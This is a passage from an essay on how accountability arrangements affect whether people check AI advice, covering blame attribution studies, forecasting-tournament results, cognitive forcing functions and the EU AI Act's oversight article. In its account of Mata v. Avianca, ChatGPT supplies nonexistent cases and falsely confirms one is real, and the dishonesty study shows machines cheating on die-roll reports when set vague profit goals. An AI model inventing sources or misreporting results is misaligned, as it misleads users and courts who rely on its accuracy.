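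Some people avoid explanations because they don't see how useful explanations are. In another experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused an AI to rate a borrower high-risk. He then told them that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, participants now had grounds to distrust the rating. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan first guided participants through the logic.

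### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

Delegation can also make it easier to behave badly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they could set a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without telling it exactly what to do, fewer than a fifth were honest.

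The experiments concern moral conduct, not depth of thought. Someone who chooses a vague goal so that the machine will cheat for them may have thought carefully about that choice. But the result suggests that people value being able to say they never told the machine to cheat, even when nobody will ask.

### How onlookers share out blame

Onlookers sometimes blame a person less when an AI was involved. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. They rated the human's responsibility at 5.56, 4.44 and 3.87 respectively on a seven-point scale. But the scenarios with more AI also described a human with less authority, so participants may have been responding to that instead.

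In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that the more people blamed a machine, the less they blamed the human. Across three studies, people assigned blame according to whether the person or the machine had broken a norm. This suggests that the manager's excuse will work best if the chatbot made an obvious error and she did everything others expected of her. If they expected her to check its figures, pointing to the chatbot also draws attention to her failure to do so.

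Other research suggests that people still look for a human to blame. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for accidents than passengers in ordinary taxis, though neither group controlled the vehicle. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people held a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an AI system may therefore be giving onlookers someone to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) raises this concern about lending and hiring, where pairing an employee with an AI can make the employee seem the main person responsible.

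### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

The manager also has to consider how others would judge her for rejecting the advice. The best evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public judged doctors the way jurors might.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a treatment. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they did not similarly favour the doctor for rejecting the advice and giving the standard treatment.

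Doctors therefore gained most when the AI agreed with ordinary practice. But the second finding shows that the advice also mattered. If people had cared only about whether doctors provided standard care, those who rejected unusual advice to do so should have been clearly safer.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. This fell to 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance, so the AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection. When the AI had found the bleed, 73 per cent sided with the patient.

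Learning about the AI's error rates changed participants' judgments. When they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, about 49 per cent sided with the patient even though the AI had found the bleed. When they learned that it was wrong about only 1 per cent of the scans it called clear, about a third sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. So "the AI missed it too" is a better excuse when people know the AI is rarely wrong when it calls a scan clear. The false-alarm rate had a much weaker effect for cancer.

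Blame for overruling an AI can make following it the safer choice. Suppose the manager expects a bad decision to cost her $50,000 if the chatbot recommended it and $75,000 if the chatbot advised against it. If q is the chance that the chatbot is wrong, following it costs her $50,000 × q on average, and overruling it costs her $75,000 × (1 − q). She is better off overruling it only if q is above 0.6. If both mistakes cost the company the same amount, the company would want her to overrule it whenever q is above 0.5.

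This also makes checking less valuable to her. A check that leaves her 55 per cent sure that the chatbot is wrong won't change what she does, so she gains nothing from it. In the earlier model, her share of the loss was a single number, but here it depends on whether she followed the advice.

The juror experiments don't show how large this difference is in practice. Their participants read short scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The radiology experiment also covered only missed diagnoses. A radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery might face a good deal of blame.

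Workplaces also differ in whether employees have to justify following the AI or overriding it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) examined workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, evaluating and overriding the AI's output was part of a clinician's expected work. In the management cases, employers expected people to follow the output and to justify any departure from it, which gives employees an excuse for following bad advice.

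### Lawyers and loan officers

Courts have rejected the excuse when lawyers had a duty to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a federal court in New York sanctioned two of the passenger's lawyers. One of them, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents, and several of the cases it gave him didn't exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases because he trusted Schwartz.

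Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He didn't object to lawyers using AI for help, but he held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. He also gave considerable weight to the fact that they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them.

In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI tools and other online sources. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The High Court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

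These rulings show that the excuse can fail badly, but they don't show how the prospect of punishment affects lawyers' checking. Lawyers who find a false citation in time correct it before filing, so a judge never sees it. The English case shows that two years of publicity about *Mata* hadn't made every lawyer check.

Employees may also avoid the excuse when it would be true. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a large German bank that researchers followed for six years. An AI system made the loan decisions, and loan officers couldn't overrule them but still had to justify them to customers. An officer could truthfully have told a rejected customer that the system had decided.

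Many officers hid the AI's role instead, because they feared that customers would stop seeing them as experts. They blamed a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds, even when the AI hadn't used those criteria. Customers often left confused, and some moved to other banks. The officers had no power to change the decisions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would have checked them if they could have changed them. But it shows that blaming an AI can backfire, since a manager who often says that the chatbot decided gives her director a reason to ask why he needs her.

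### Does expecting less blame make people check less?

These studies don't establish what people do when they think the machine will be blamed for an error. The juror experiments didn't measure how carefully doctors check AI advice, and Chan varied pay, not blame. The students who checked more in the cockpit experiment knew the other instruments were always right, so they could hardly blame the aid for an error.

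In Douer and Meyer's study, participants who were watched gave the systems almost exactly the same weight as people in an earlier study who had done the same task without an observer. This is a weak test of whether being watched matters, because the observers were fellow students who couldn't question or punish anyone, and the comparison was between two separate studies.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group, described in Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* The researchers gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. They told the managers that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI team member called Alex-3 or a human team member called Alex. The documents were the same in each case, and 813 managers gave reliable responses.

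Overall, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23 per cent of those surveyed, it reduced error detection by about 16 per cent, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the reduction as 18 per cent and does not limit it to that group. It also reports that managers' individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points and the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8.

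So the same label reduced both felt accountability and measured scrutiny, as the blame explanation predicts. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers belonged to this group, there were only about 60 of them per label, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about half a standard deviation. The managers also divided up accountability after reviewing the documents, so some may have felt less responsible because they had checked less. The experiment measured who they held accountable, which may differ from who they expected their superiors to blame.

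Wiles suggests another explanation, that managers may check less because they trust their organisation not to assign them a bad AI employee. But the managers who caught fewer errors were also more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents, which is hard to explain if they trusted the work. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described this to Fortune (2026) as "passing the buck".

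The blame explanation doesn't easily account for the managers who thought they were reviewing a human's work. According to Krass, they were the most careful reviewers. Yet a human subordinate can take the blame much more convincingly than a machine, because an employer can discipline or dismiss him. If having someone else to blame were enough to make people check less, these managers should have been careless with Alex's documents too.

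## Which arrangements keep people reasoning for themselves?

An employer can decide what the manager has to explain, who will read her explanation, and whether she sees the chatbot's answer before thinking about the question herself, though it can't easily change whom she secretly expects to blame for a bad decision.

### Answering for the process or the result

Most psychologists who study judgment would rather hold people accountable for how they reach a decision (process accountability) than for how it turns out (outcome accountability). Patil and colleagues report that in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), process accountability brought people's stated certainty closer to how often they were right.

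Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, in a passage quoted in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). Outcome accountability may also make people too anxious to think flexibly, whereas people who are accountable for their process know they will be safe if they use a method they can defend.

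Patil and colleagues doubt that the groups in the experiments differed only in the type of accountability. Researchers usually told people in the process groups that someone would interview them about their thinking, which may have suggested that their views mattered. People in the outcome groups often got only a bonus for good results and never spoke to anyone. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore come from being treated with respect.

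The advantage also depends on the task. In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that process accountability improved judgments when each piece of information counted separately, but not in "configural" tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. The warehouse decision is partly configural, since a half-empty building is a much bigger problem if the lease has ten years to run than if it ends next month. Even the benefit in simple tasks may be unreliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues found none in the similar experiments described earlier.

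### A ten-month test

Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts whenever they liked. Everyone first took 90 minutes of training in forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

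The researchers then randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. Half of the process score came from actions such as updating forecasts, linking to sources and opening news stories, and the other half came from ratings of the forecasters' written reasons.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, her score is

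(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is statistically reliable but modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. It was smaller for individual forecasters, at 0.018 points, and a second measure of individual accuracy showed no reliable difference overall. Individuals in the two groups did equally well on early questions, but those who were accountable for accuracy did better on later ones. A single laboratory session would have missed this later difference.

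Chang and colleagues think these forecasters had more freedom to try new methods and keep what worked. But they also received an accuracy score each time a question closed, about three times a month. People in the process group learned how each question turned out, but saw a breakdown of their accuracy only after the season ended. The growing gap may therefore come partly from better feedback. Shaw and Nave's experiment has a similar limitation because it combined payment with feedback.

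A separate comparison found a larger difference, of 0.49 standard deviations, between people held accountable for accuracy and people who weren't held accountable at all. The unaccountable group got neither training nor feedback, and Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups weren't well matched. Feedback might explain the difference, but training probably doesn't, because it had no detectable effect on accuracy among other forecasters who were held accountable for results.

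Process accountability helped forecasters share what they knew. When other people read the process group's reasons, they changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the accuracy group's reasons. About 85 per cent of these changes improved the forecast, whichever group the reasons came from. So in 1,000 readings, the process group's reasons would lead to about 90 improved forecasts and the accuracy group's to about 70.

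### How a good process becomes box-ticking

In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more were more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Perhaps good forecasters linked to sources and updated often because they were following events closely. Rewarding links and updates can produce more of both without making anyone follow events more closely.

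Process accountability can decay into box-ticking once employees know which steps their employer looks for, because the easiest defence is then to carry out those steps where the employer can see them. Chang and colleagues made this harder by explaining their scoring method only in general terms, so forecasters didn't know exactly which actions counted. Most employers publish their procedures, and chatbots have made some of them very easy to follow. If the director wants evidence that the manager considered alternatives to closing the warehouse, the manager can have a chatbot write a paragraph on alternatives in ten seconds.

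Tetlock and Mellers describe the same danger for American intelligence analysts. A 2007 directive told analysts, among other things, to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and include alternative analysis where appropriate. These habits are sensible, but analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous to their superiors instead of understanding the country they study.

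People can manipulate outcome measures too. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, managers changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to make earnings rise steadily. An intelligence office could improve its accuracy score by making more easy predictions. Some results also make a correct forecast look wrong, such as when the government prevents an attack that analysts warned about.

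Outcome accountability may also change which mistakes people make without improving their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts who must say whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. If their superiors punish them mainly for missing a weapons programme, they will raise more alarms, including more false ones.

Tetlock and Mellers therefore suggest testing mixtures of outcome and process accountability. Some banks, for example, reward traders for profits but set limits on risk, and a trader who breaks the limits can lose her job even if she made money. In the forecasting tournament, the mixed system came close to outcome accountability on accuracy and to process accountability on persuasiveness, at 9.9 per cent. This makes it a reasonable choice for decisions whose results, unlike those of the warehouse closure, arrive quickly.

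### Reviewers whose views are hard to guess

If the manager doesn't know what her reviewer thinks, she can't simply tell him what he wants to hear. Tetlock and Mellers say an intelligence agency could choose whether analysts know the views of the colleagues they answer to before submitting their work. But they list this as one of many variables that might matter, alongside the reviewer's status, manner and tolerance of dissent, and report no test of it on analysts. The main evidence is still the 1989 experiment with students, and the two later theses didn't reproduce its gain in complexity.

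Keeping the reviewer's name secret may not be enough to keep people reasoning for themselves. Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviewers can miss errors because they all think alike, or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. An analyst who works with such reviewers can guess what any of them will say. *Do the Right Thing* calls a related problem "policy bolstering". The advertising staff described earlier could lean towards their department's style of reasoning even without knowing which of its directors would question them.

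The forecasting tournament offers a more practical model. On average, about 11 people from outside the competition rated each forecaster's written reasons, after the researchers had removed the forecaster's name and forecast. Forecasters could still guess what kind of argument the raters would like, but couldn't please them by giving a forecast they agreed with. A company could do something similar by randomly choosing a reviewer from another department after the manager has submitted her report.

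The reviewer would need time to learn about warehouses and might still miss things a specialist would see. The manager might fill her report with weak points in case one of them matters to the reviewer. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, the students who expected to answer to interviewers whose views they didn't know gave the most weight to Robert's tennis habits.

### Making people stop before they accept

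Other arrangements work through the software instead of the reviewer. A cognitive forcing function makes people do something, or wait, before they can accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions on AI advice. These hold back the AI's recommendation or require people to give their own answer before they see it. They reduced overreliance more than simply showing people explanations did, but people tended to prefer and trust the designs that helped them less. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, so forcing may help least the people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

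Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly with people low in need for cognition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists cognitive forcing among the methods that help but cites only one study for that rating.

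A milder approach is to give people only part of the AI's explanation or solution, so that they have to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which partial solutions made people rely less on wrong answers than no explanation did, but were less effective than complete solutions. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations help when they make checking easy. If the software hides part of the working, the user has to think more but has fewer steps in which to find a mistake.

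Forcing functions also can't address every reason for following a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence (weak automation bias) from people who see it and follow the machine anyway (strong automation bias). Making the manager wait might get her to open the lease. If she has already read it and believes the chatbot knows better, waiting longer won't help. She would need a reason to doubt the chatbot's authority. The paper proposes tools that supply such reasons or prompt reflection, but its argument for them is philosophical.

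People can end up obeying even a checklist, one of the original forcing functions, instead of reasoning for themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Seventy-five per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Current AI systems often show users a plan before carrying out a task, so users can object early. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing functions help people do this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising an article, each with a plan and a draft produced by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

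Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button marked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who asked "what if" accepted it most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the group that clicked "Proceed". Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful. The assumptions prompt didn't measurably increase their mental workload.

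Two features of the experiment make it hard to tell whether looking for assumptions is itself a better way of thinking. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions for each step and offered possible answers, while the "what if" questions came from a template. Some people may have noticed an error because the suggested answers pointed to it. The assumptions group also ended with 45 people, compared with 60 in the "Proceed" group. Participants joined the groups in rotation, so about 15 more must have dropped out of the assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been more patient.

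The paper's analyses are also inconsistent. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In a model that adjusts for differences between participants, it gave the least accurate, with less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of being right. The model also reverses the order of the other groups and shows the tasks with errors as easier, although they were harder in the raw figures. These reversals would make sense if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. In that case, the assumptions prompt made feedback considerably more accurate, but if the model is correct as printed, the prompt made it less accurate.

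### Judging first and consulting afterwards

The simplest arrangement meant to make a manager think for herself is to have her reach her own view before she opens the chatbot. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order, but mostly because researchers need a first answer to measure what the AI changed. The experiments rarely compared it with showing the advice from the start, so their frequent use of it isn't evidence that it makes people think better.

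It does give the manager and the AI a chance to make independent judgments, which are more useful together than a judgment and a copy of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly on her own and the AI answers 80 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the results on average are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager right** | 56 | 14 |
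| **Manager wrong** | 24 | 6 |

She and the AI agree on 62 of the 100 questions, and 56 of those shared answers (about 90 per cent) are right. The 38 questions they disagree on include 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes, so she can check only those 38 and still have a chance to catch most of its errors. If she had read the AI's answers first and copied them, they would agree on every question, and she could not use that agreement to judge which answers were right.

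Having two judgments doesn't by itself improve accuracy. If she always accepts the AI's answer when they disagree, she gets 80 right, the same as the AI, and if she always keeps her own, she gets 70. To beat the AI, she has to correctly settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or about 63 per cent.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures of how well people do this. The first is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and their own is wrong. The second is how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. If the manager switches in 18 of the 24 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps her answer in 7 of the 14 where only she was right, she scores 75 per cent on the first measure and 50 per cent on the second. With the 56 cases they both got right, she has 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 right answers, one more than the AI.

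In practice, mistakes are often correlated. Most people are drawn to the same wrong answer on a puzzle like the bat and ball, and if an AI gives that answer too, the agreement makes the answer seem more reliable than it is.

Judging first also gives people a position to defend. In the 1989 experiment, accountable people turned to defensive bolstering when they had already committed to a position. If the manager has to tell her director what she thinks before she consults the chatbot, she may read its answer mainly for reasons to keep her own, and so miss some of the 24 cases in which it could have corrected her. The laboratory experiments are a poor guide to this risk because most used lay people or online workers who had no boss to impress.

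But commitment had no such effect on the 1989 participants who didn't have to answer to anyone. This suggests keeping the manager's first judgment private and holding her to account only for the final one. The disadvantage is that she can skip the first judgment, or type in a guess, without anyone noticing.

She could also list the main considerations on each side, without a verdict, before she consults the chatbot. In a 1989 study, answering to an audience whose views they didn't know helped people only if they hadn't yet taken a position. The director could see from the list that she had started thinking, and she wouldn't have a conclusion to protect. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an AI's advice and comparing how well people catch them after first writing a list, a private verdict or a verdict their evaluator will see.

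All these versions take time, and an employer that requires them for every decision gives up much of the time the AI was meant to save. The software could instead hold back its answer on a random tenth of cases, and the employer would keep most of the time saved. Once the employer learned the right answers to those cases, it would also have a record of how often the manager and the AI are wrong when neither has seen the other's work.

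### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require some attention to these problems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk AI systems must allow human oversight while in use. The people who oversee a system should be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

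Remaining aware of a bias falls far short of checking. In the earlier cockpit research, learning about the bias didn't help students notice the events their aid missed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also see a mismatch between the causes of the bias and how the law divides responsibility between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the manager gets five minutes or an hour to read the report.

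The article sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. An organisation generally can't act on an identification unless at least two competent people separately verify it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks may work better than the two-person cockpit crews did. But both checkers start with the name the system gave them, so neither makes the independent judgment that would be most useful.

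Providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The Commission's text includes changes made by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The package postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
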